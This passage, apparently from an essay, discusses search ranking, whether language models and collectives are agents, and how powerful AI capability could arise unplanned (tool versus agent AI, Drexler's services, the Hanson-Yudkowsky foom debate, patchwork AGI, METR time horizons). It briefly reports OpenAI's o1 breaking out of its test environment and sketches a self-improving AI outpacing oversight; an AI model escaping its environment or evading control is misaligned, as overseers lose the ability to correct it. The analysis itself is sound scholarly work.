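Brin and Page knew that advertisers were already trying to mislead search engines. They suggested that a variant of PageRank could make deliberate deception nearly impossible, but this was far too optimistic. Nayak recalled the rise of content farms, large sites full of useless articles that exist to attract searchers and show them advertisements. These sites exploited a signal that judged pages partly by how many others linked to them, so Google had to develop new signals. Ranking can also influence sites in useful ways. When more people began to use phones, Google told developers that it would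 rank mobile-friendly sites higher in mobile searches, which gave them a strong reason to build such sites.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the damage in *Is Google Getting Worse?* by tracking the results for 7,392 product-review queries for a year. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* reports that most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, in which the publisher earns a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. A significant number were outright spam.

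The headline overstates the study's findings. Google's results seemed to improve somewhat over the year, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*. Google's changes to its ranking helped until spammers adapted. Product reviews are also among the most profitable pages to manipulate, so the figures are weak evidence about searches on other subjects, such as medieval poetry. The study is better evidence of a continuing contest between Google and spammers than of a steady decline in results.

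Map software has the same problem. An app that finds the fastest route for each driver can send thousands of drivers down the same side street and slow it down, even when the app has measured the traffic correctly.

### Are language models more like search engines or minds?

If a search engine mostly passes on human judgement, a large language model may do so too. It learns from an enormous body of human writing by predicting which words come next. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that such models belong with print, search engines, markets and bureaucracies, and that thinking of them as intelligent agents is a mistake. (The other two authors are the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans.)

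They start from the fact that large societies rely on summaries, such as prices, as Hayek described them, or election results. Each leaves out most of the detail but lets people act together on what remains. In their view, a language model summarises a large part of written culture. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also rearrange the material, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

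Henry Farrell had argued much of this earlier, in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). He wrote that markets, bureaucracies and language models all have tendencies that no particular person's wishes explain, and that people therefore mistake them for beings with minds.

In their 2025 paper, Farrell and colleagues contrast all this with people and other animals, who act on a changing world, revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. According to the paper, large models have "no conception of truth and falsity", and making them bigger will not turn them into agents.

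That is a fairly good description of a model that only produces text, but a poor one of the AI agents of 2026. An agent asked to fix a program can run it, read the error message, guess the cause, change the code and run it again. It is acting on something outside its training data, and the result changes what it does next. Whether or not it has a conception of truth, it can find out that it was wrong, which a library catalogue cannot do.

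AI agents also take steps that nobody spelled out. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. People still set most of the overall goals, but that alone doesn't make these systems comparable to a catalogue, since an employee who works on assigned projects is an agent too.

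Farrell and colleagues wrote that nothing in principle prevents a machine from seeking the truth, but that every existing attempt was very far from human abilities. The second claim is out of date. Their prediction about scale is harder to assess, because developers enlarged their models but also trained them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and gave them tools.

Much of the paper doesn't depend on whether the models are agents that can plan. For example, a model trained to do well on average will tend to be least accurate about whatever is rare in its data, so heavy use could make culture more uniform. The models' owners may also profit at the expense of the people whose writing made the models possible.

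### From finding pages to answering and acting

The two technologies have also been merging. The notes of Nayak's call describe FastSearch, a Google system that retrieves web pages so that Gemini, its chatbot, can base its answers on them. Google was rethinking its search engine from the ground up, with language models in a larger role. The federal court found that some AI products now do much the same job as a search engine, and its 2025 ruling also discusses Circle to Search and Google Lens as new ways to start a search.

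In July 2025, Google said that AI Overviews, the written answers it shows above its links, had more than two billion monthly users. In October 2025, OpenAI said that more than 800 million people were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week.

A written answer saves the user from opening several pages, but it makes it easier to skip comparing them. It may also leave the engine with less human judgement to learn from, because people who read the answer and leave click on fewer results. Publishers would then have fewer visitors to pay for their work. Follow-up questions could replace some of the lost information, but the engine may not be able to tell a satisfied reader from one who has given up, since both may close the window.

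Other products carry out tasks, such as ordering groceries, where a search engine would only list shops. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an AI agent that does such tasks by clicking and typing in a web browser.

Some AI-risk thinkers had hoped that developers would stop short of building agents. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool works out which action would score best and displays it, and a person decides what to do. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky also named Google Search as a tool and thought very capable AI could take the same form. Such a system would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to bring about a result.

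The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would lose out to agents, first for economic reasons. People would rather be taken to their destination than be given excellent driving directions. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the system down. If human approval takes up half the time in a stock-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed (Amdahl's law). A rival system that doesn't need human approval can go much faster.

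Human checks can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mainly chose between moves the program suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. It can also behave exactly like a tool by taking no actions, so in principle it should never do worse, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Language models complicate the argument because they acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world. Agents may need that kind of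 learning as a foundation, even if they later surpass it.

The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?* makes the same point about the leading AI companies, which build agents to meet user demand and make money. The engineer Eric Drexler expects much of AI's ability to come as separate services instead of one general agent, though *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him taking for granted that concerns about agents are important. Branwen accepts that laws and fears of rare disasters or hacking could slow the change or stop it in some fields. For example, a bank might let an agent compare mortgages long before it let one sign for a loan. But requiring a person to sign will do little good if that person approves hundreds of loans a day and has stopped reading them.

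## When does a collective count as an agent?

The argument over tools and agents assumes that people can tell them apart. This is harder with a collective, because every member can be an agent without the whole being one. A bus queue, for example, has no plans of its own, even though everyone in it does.

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives a much-discussed account of when a group has aims of its own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List writes that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen walks there. A supermarket chain can meet the same conditions. Its stock records represent what is on the shelves, its sales targets set out what it wants, and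 its buyers order more rice when stocks are too low to meet the targets. None of this requires the chain to be conscious. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

On this account, firms, courts, universities and states can be group agents if they are suitably organised. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike. Strikers cooperate and may share an intention, but each still makes their own decisions, so an observer can explain the strike without treating them as a single agent.

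### When majorities contradict themselves

A group that acts on its beliefs needs consistent beliefs, and voting does not guarantee them. Suppose a company's three directors agree to build a factory only if demand is going to grow (P) and the company can borrow cheaply (Q). They vote on P, on Q and on "P and Q".

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
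| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most directors on the board believe that demand will grow, and most believe that loans will be cheap, but most reject the claim that both will happen, even though each director's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the board adopted all three majority views, its sales staff would plan for growing demand and its finance staff for cheap loans, but the company would still refuse to build the factory that those two beliefs together justify.

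The directors can avoid the contradiction by voting only on P and on Q and inferring the rest from the results. The company then builds, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If they instead vote only on "P and Q", the company doesn't build, but it can no longer accept both P and Q. It must either reject P or Q, although most directors believe each, or take no official view on one of them.

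Sometimes the company holds a view that no director holds. Suppose there is a further requirement, that the company will get planning permission (R), and that A doubts only R, B doubts only Q and C doubts only P. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on them separately will build the factory. Yet no director believes that all the requirements hold, so all three would have voted against building.

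List cites general proofs that a group cannot, in general, stay consistent if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that same question. The members' opinions on all the questions, taken together, may still determine everything the group believes. A group's views can differ from its members' views in this sense. Someone could work out what the company would do from the directors' opinions and the board's voting rule, but not from the opinions alone.

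Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses a case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one. The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground separately.

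Court rulings also allow an empirical check. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compared the influence on later cases of reasoning that most of a court's judges supported with that of premises that the court stated but only a minority supported. Equal influence would have suggested that the court had a mind of its own. The paper found no gap between the court's attitudes and its judges', which is evidence against the idea that lawyers in practice treat courts as having separate minds. This does not change the arithmetic of the dilemma, since a board or a court still has to choose a voting rule.

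### Judging a system by its behaviour

Outsiders often can't inspect a group's records or procedures, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that needs only behaviour. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means predicting what it will do by assuming it has beliefs and goals. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent. People can predict a volcano better by using physics, and an alarm clock better by knowing how its designer meant it to work.

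To judge whether a collective has a goal, an observer needs a long enough record of its behaviour and a rival method of prediction that the goal-based one must beat. Without a rival, an observer could credit anything with a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One could call that its goal, but this adds nothing if we already know that it is stuck.

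Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned the idea of prediction into a measurement. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction is

U = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Here q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. When these three values are positive, a person benefits from the country's pollution up to a point, and the last term is the harm from the world total. The researchers changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent with a formula of the same form. They compared this with predicting that nothing would change.

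When the median vote decided the level, treating countries as agents cut the error by 88.6%. Under a scheme that charges voters for the losses their votes impose on others, it cut the error by 95.0%. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9.3% larger than from predicting no change, though a lottery is hard for any model to predict. So whether a country behaves like an agent can depend on its voting rule as well as on its citizens. The simulation is an easy case because the formula for countries copies the one for citizens, and real firms would give much messier results.

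Behaviour alone can also be misleading evidence of agency, because a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as a plug that an engineer chose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for a causal test, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm passes because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

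Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose three times in four and on the opposite side otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, the two figures swap. A real mouse that has had time to learn this will start going left, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right won't change.

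Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse adapts in order to get the cheese. If its choice no longer affects whether it gets any, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. The test therefore requires someone who can change the consequences of an action, and a system that has a chance to learn about the change. Researchers can rarely change the consequences of a large firm's actions, though a new tax or a new competitor may change them.

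*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sorts kinds of agency instead of testing for it. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie classes three as conventional, three as contested and two as controversial. A corporation is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency, but whether it can also be a moral agent is contested. In the two controversial combinations, an individual non-human, such as an AI system, is a legal or moral agent.

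The typology helps keep legal and moral questions apart, but it can't show whether a particular system qualifies. Applying it requires knowing what the law recognises and, for moral agency, something about intentions. A group of AI agents is collective and non-human, like a corporation, but that doesn't give it a corporation's legal standing.

### Applying the tests

| System | Beliefs, goals and capacity to act | Intentional stance | Causal test | 2026 typology |
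|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Usually yes, through records, targets and staff | Usually yes; the profit motive predicts a lot | Yes, where it adjusts to new consequences | Collective, non-human; conventional as a legal agent, contested as a moral one |
| Market | No; nothing encodes a goal for the whole | Mostly no; the traders' aims predict more | Traders yes, the whole market no | No clear place |
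| Search engine (program alone) | Doubtful; it has an index but only a fixed way of scoring pages | Borderline; useful to users, less so to engineers | No, until someone retrains it | No standing apart from its owner |
| Language model | Disputed | Often yes | Depends on whether it can learn of the change while working | Individual, non-human; controversial |
| Group of AI agents | Depends on shared records, goals and procedures | Depends; prediction errors can measure it | Yes, if the group adapts as a whole | Collective, non-human; no settled status |

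The case for agency is clearest for firms. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

Markets are harder to classify. A price carries information, much as a belief does, but no part of the market records a goal for the market as a whole. In a textbook market, with perfect competition and no side effects, people trade the amount that maximises the combined gains of buyers and sellers, so one could predict that amount by treating the market as an agent with that goal. But the same prediction already follows from the traders' own aims, and treating the market as an agent gives the wrong prediction once there are side effects. An agent that wanted the greatest overall benefit would take account of the harm done when the tin mine poisoned the river, which the market price leaves out.

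The best way to predict a search engine's results depends on who is predicting them. A user can predict them well by assuming that the engine is trying to find relevant pages, but an engineer who knows the ranking formula can do better by working through it.

The case for calling language models agents has grown stronger since 2022. Kenton and colleagues argued then that a trained AI system is not, in general, an agent on its own, because training fixes its policy and it can't adapt afterwards. But they also noted that their test is easy to run on people, because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. One can now do this with many language models too. An AI agent that reads that a command will delete files instead of copying them can stop using the command, even though the numbers it learned in training stay the same. A model that produces one piece of text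 and never sees the result has a much weaker claim to being an agent.

Some philosophers set a stricter standard. Fourie describes the enactivist view, which ties agency to how living things maintain themselves and set their own norms for survival. Barandiaran and Almendros apply this view and conclude that current language models are not agents. A firm arguably comes closer to this standard than a language model, since it has to earn enough to stay in business.

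Whether a group of AI agents counts as an agent itself depends on how its members are organised. A thousand agents that each book a holiday for a different customer are like pedestrians on a street. Agents that share a task list, pool what they learn and have a way to settle disagreements are more like a firm. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems could accidentally form such a "super-agent", with goals that none of them has alone. But they also proved that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if every member follows a rule that would stay the same however the world changed.

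### Where does the system end?

Some of these verdicts depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, but the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

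Search works the same way. Suppose people start leaving long pages immediately. A ranking program that nobody retrains will keep putting long pages at the top. The company that runs it will notice the change in clicks and retrain it to rank those pages lower. The program fails the causal test on its own but passes it together with the company. If the retraining is automatic, the system that passes may not need to include any people except the users who click.

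Which parts we count as the system can affect judgements about its safety. Critics worry that recommendation systems nudge people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Some researchers proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. They argued that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this argument. If engineers build the user model from past clicks, the model will reflect how people respond to being nudged. A change in how recommendations influence people would then change the model and, through it, the recommendations. By their test, the system could therefore be steering people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Someone who looked only at the recommending program and took the user model as given would miss this.

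Whether a system counts as one agent or two can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. In a common design for AI that learns by trial and error, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and a component called the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor aims only to follow the critic's ratings. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that, in a simple one-step case, the one-agent description is a valid simplification of the two-agent one.

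Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that we can't say whether something is an agent until we choose its boundary, which causes to consider, what counts as a real goal and what counts as adapting. They consider these choices arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of perspective instead of a property of the system.

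The two positions are closer on boundaries than they look. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the carriage or the track, but once that choice is made, the speed is a fact. Similarly, it is a fact that the ranking program doesn't adapt by itself and that the company does. Abel and colleagues have a stronger case about goals, since two people who agree on the boundary may still disagree about which goals are worth taking seriously.

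### Is it only a manner of speaking?

When people say that Microsoft wants higher profits, a sceptic can take this as shorthand for what its managers and shareholders want. The philosopher Velasquez, whose work Fourie summarises, argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, a corporation has only "as if" beliefs and intentions, because it lacks the conscious mind in which a person's beliefs and intentions exist.

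List replies that people accept gravity and electromagnetic fields as real because physicists can't explain events without them. Economists and political scientists likewise explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think that firms and states are agents. Velasquez's distinction matters a good deal for blame but less for prediction, where "as if" intentions are enough.

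A better objection is that social scientists may not need group agents, because members vote strategically. Suppose the factory board votes only on P and on Q. Director B thinks that demand will grow but that loans will be expensive, and so opposes the factory. By voting insincerely against P, B can defeat it by two votes to one and stop the company from building. Someone who treated the company as an agent would conclude that it doesn't expect demand to grow, although Director C is the only director who holds that view. To understand the decision, one has to look at the individual directors. How often this happens in real organisations is an empirical question, and comparing prediction errors, as Jørgensen and colleagues did, is one way to investigate it.

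Some firms may also be too incoherent to count as agents. A sales department may promise features that the engineers have already cancelled, or two divisions may bid against each other for the same supplier. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporate strategy also suggest this. List holds that a group can be an agent even if its members disagree, as long as we still have to treat it as one to explain its overall behavior. This is convincing for a board that argues, votes and then carries out its decision, but less so for a company where each decision falls to whichever manager happens to be responsible, which is close to letting a randomly chosen person decide each time.

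Such a company might still be an agent in some matters, such as setting prices, because every manager can see the sales figures, but it might not be one when it plans for the next decade. Kenton and colleagues note that individual humans, too, may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and easy to manipulate, like tools, in others.

### Agents that nobody has recognised

On both Dennett's and List's accounts, a collective may be an agent that nobody has recognised, because nobody has tried treating it as one. Dennett holds that being an agent means being predictable when treated as one. List holds that an agent must have beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, and he treats successful prediction only as evidence that it does.

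Legal personhood is a poor guide to whether a collective is an agent. A shell company with no staff is a legal person but makes no decisions, and an illegal cartel may set prices across a whole industry without being a legal person.

A negative result from the causal test can mislead too. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues describe will find an agent only if investigators measure an outcome the agent pursues, or a step towards it. They must also be able to change how the agent's actions affect what they measure and give it a chance to respond. Suppose the pricing programs of several supermarkets have come to keep milk prices high. An inspector examining each program separately may find only that it follows its rivals' prices. The inspector would have to measure the supermarkets' combined profit, change what affects it and see whether the programs adjust as a group to find out whether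 they act together to protect that profit.

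## Can powerful capability arise without anyone planning it?

If several supermarkets' pricing programs together keep milk expensive, people will probably say that nobody planned it. They could mean that this capability was accidental, uncoordinated or unnoticed. It was accidental if no manager ever wanted a joint price. It was uncoordinated if each manager bought a program that tracks rivals' prices, but nobody designed what the programs would do together. It was unnoticed if the managers hoped for higher prices all along but didn't realize when the programs had raised them.

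The language model GPT-2 is a small example of an ability arising by accident. OpenAI trained it in 2019 to predict the next word on web pages, after filtering out pages that were not in English. About 10 megabytes of French remained in the roughly 40 gigabytes of text, and the model learned from it to translate French into English. It translated far worse than dedicated systems, but OpenAI's researchers wrote that the result surprised them. They had wanted a model that could do many tasks, but they had not planned for this one.

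Uncoordinated gains can be much larger. In 2012 a program called AlexNet was a breakthrough in recognising objects in photographs. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a program as good as AlexNet has since fallen by about a factor of three a year, or a factor of 243 in five years. They attribute this mostly to many small changes adding up rather than to a few breakthroughs. Research teams planned these changes individually, without anyone planning the overall reduction.

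Capability goes unnoticed when the tests are too easy to measure it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, ranged from 5 hours to 66, or from less than one working day to more than eight, because the test tasks had become too easy. Anthropic had certainly meant to build a capable agent, but METR could not tell where in that range the model's capability lay.

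### Many directions at once

One reason to expect powerful AI without a master plan is that researchers are pursuing it in many ways, and only one has to succeed. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computation, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research. If each route independently had a 30% chance of working within some period, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

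But the routes are not independent. All four might stall if developers had no quick way to tell whether a new system was better than the old one, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A 40% chance of a bottleneck that blocked every route would lower the 76% to about 46%.

Advances in different fields also multiply each other's effects. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computation, and better algorithms make each unit of it go about three times as far. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 11 a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still give a factor of about 4.5. A chip designer in one country can therefore make a programmer's work in another more powerful without either knowing about the other.

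This is a good argument that no single person controls the pace of AI development, but a much weaker one that powerful capability arises by accident, because most of the people involved are trying to make AI more capable. Somebody also has to bring the chips, money and algorithms together, and companies start their largest training runs deliberately.

### Services instead of a mind

Perhaps nobody has to bring everything together in one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that many limited systems could jointly do whatever a general intelligence could, an arrangement he calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating text into another language. To translate superbly, it might need to know more chemistry, history and psychology than any human translator, but its job would still end when it returned the text,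 and it would not need to make plans about the world.

However many services there are, customers will want something that none of them provides. Drexler's answer is to add a service that develops new ones. Research and development consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and dealing with complaints. People do much of this work, but if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these tasks too. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) sums this up by saying that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

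Suppose a hospital wants a program that reschedules operations whenever a scanner breaks down. One service asks the hospital what it needs, another designs and trains the program, and a third tests it. The hospital now has a system that can schedule operations, though none of the three services can do so. The development services can also build better development services, so the group could improve faster and faster even though no system in it rewrites itself.

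Drexler meant this picture partly as a recommendation, since he thought bounded services would be easier to control than a general agent. People intend each service, but nobody has to intend what all the services can do together. If together they came to match a general intelligence, that would be an uncoordinated capability.

Someone who wants to make money might still prefer to give one agent an open-ended goal rather than commission a service for every step, much as Branwen argued about tools. The technology also developed differently from what Drexler's report described. GPT-2 appeared a month after the report, and developers have since put translation, programming and much else into single models. His separation of development from use has held up better. A company spends enormous resources training a model, then sells its help with one task at a time.

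### One project or a whole economy?

A system of services could develop across a whole economy or inside a single company. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects 2008 posts in which the two argued over a similar question. ("Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid improvement of itself.) Robin Hanson, an economist, expected progress to come from many small advances across an economy, while Yudkowsky expected one local project to pull far ahead.

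Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Despite this head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions had not made the team radically productive, even at inventing. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

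Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison for an AI that improves its own design, because an engineer with a mouse still has the same brain. Such an AI can use its improved mind to make the next improvement, and it can also expand onto more hardware. He argued that past a certain point, improvements would set off more improvements until the AI came near the limits of its hardware.

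Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most deeply about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, meaning a few deep insights into how to learn. Hanson gave more weight to content, the store of knowledge and methods that people have built up over centuries. A small team might find the right architecture and leave everyone else behind, but it could hardly recreate a civilisation's worth of content. Hanson also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared standards and dependence on each other's products.

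Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of self-improvement. A model that includes only two quantities that speed each other up can easily predict infinite growth. Real economies have dozens of changing factors, several such feedback loops and diminishing returns, and they usually grow exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth by more than twenty factors of ten in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point, then growth by two to six factors of ten before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and more growth after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the rapid phase took two years.

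Hanson and Yudkowsky ended up arguing about whether anyone outside the project would notice the AI. Hanson pointed out that if it became visible after the first of the two years, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Yudkowsky's scenario is also partly unplanned. The researchers intend to build a powerful AI, but by default they understand too little of what they are doing. Their system begins to improve itself haphazardly and may end up with values that nobody chose.

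### A patchwork of agents

AI agents that can hire each other would be a new kind of member in Hanson's economy. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), argues that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI models. A model may reason like a doctoral student about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a network could send each task to an agent that can do it.

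In their example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them, and A combines the results into a summary. They say the group can analyse a company's finances even though no single agent in it can.

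The example is not very demanding, because a single agent that could search, read documents and run code could write the whole report. The four agents may differ only in the tools their developers gave them. A more convincing example would involve skills that are hard to combine in one system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that one source of differences in skill is the software developers put around a model. Software that guides a model through legal work step by step, for example, can make it better at law and worse at other things. Price is another source, since most businesses do not need the best model for most jobs, which creates a market for cheap specialists.

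Specialist agents are of little use to each other unless they can connect. A shared standard reduces the number of links needed, much as a head office does in a firm, because each agent needs only one adaptor instead of a separate link to every other agent. Two such standards already exist. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think standards like these could matter as much as the agents' own skills for the rise of general ability.

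The cost of connecting also affects how quickly a network grows. Suppose an agent can do a job itself for $5 or pass it to a specialist for $2. The agent should do the job itself if finding, briefing and checking the specialist costs another $4, but delegate if that cost falls to $1. When many jobs have similar margins, a modest fall in cost can make delegation worthwhile for most of them at about the same time. Businesses took a long time to reorganise around electricity and computers, and high costs could delay a patchwork AGI in the same way. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting became almost free, the network could grow faster than the means of keeping it safe.

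General ability could then arrive gradually, as agents acquired more skills, or suddenly, when someone introduced a better orchestrator. If a job has ten steps and an orchestrator picks a suitable agent for each step 90% of the time, it gets all ten right in only 35% of jobs. A new orchestrator that picks a suitable agent 99% of the time gets all ten right in 90% of jobs, even though none of the agents has improved. People or an automated process might install the new orchestrator. Agents may not need an orchestrator at all if they can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

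Tomašev and colleagues count a network that hires people for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the network sets the objectives. They concentrate on spontaneous cases because developers who deliberately assemble an AGI from modules can at least build in safeguards, while a spontaneous one might go unrecognised for some time. This is a good reason to study spontaneous cases, but it does not make them more likely.

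### From general agents to something more

*From AGI to ASI* applies similar reasoning to groups whose members are already as able as people. Genewein and colleagues expect that such agents could form fully automated companies or trade in markets of their own. People could design these groups, or the groups could emerge from the buying and selling of AI services. Centralised groups could work better than human ones because an AI chief executive could fairly literally talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of managers.

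They also describe how groups can improve themselves: specialisation saves resources, and a group can use these to add members, who can specialise further. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. But they concede that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. Most of the gains come from working in parallel. Both papers come largely from Google DeepMind and share an author, Matija Franklin, so their agreement is not independent support.

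The idea also appeared in August 2025 on a blog for Bank of England staff. In *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi argued that AGI might emerge from many narrow agents and that tests of single agents would miss it. He compared such a network to an ant colony, in which simple insects coordinate through scent trails, and to a brain, in which no neuron is intelligent alone. He also cited experiments in which simple AI agents developed group behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed.

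Ant colonies and brains are weaker analogies than they look, because evolution has selected them over millions of years for how well the whole works. Nothing selects a network of commercial agents for general intelligence, though customers do reward combinations that make money. Gharbawi's examples from AI include AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, but DeepMind built it on purpose. Behaviour that nobody programmed is also common in machine learning, where researchers reward success and leave the method to the system.

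Gharbawi's post addresses the objection that the parts of a distributed AGI could develop conflicting goals. He answers that human societies handle such conflicts through shared norms and institutions. But building those institutions took a great deal of deliberate work, so the comparison does little to show that a network would become coherent without help.

### What the evidence of 2026 changes

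To support their claim that single agents were limited, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models' time horizons on software tasks were below three hours. That figure is now out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

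The exact number is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour figure would then become anything from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours is about four times the old limit.

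Everyday work is harder for the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore succeed half the time only on tasks of around two or three hours, much shorter than on METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and a clear test of success, while an office task may depend on a conversation nobody wrote down. OpenAI's figures are also imperfect, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and their choices may have changed over the year.

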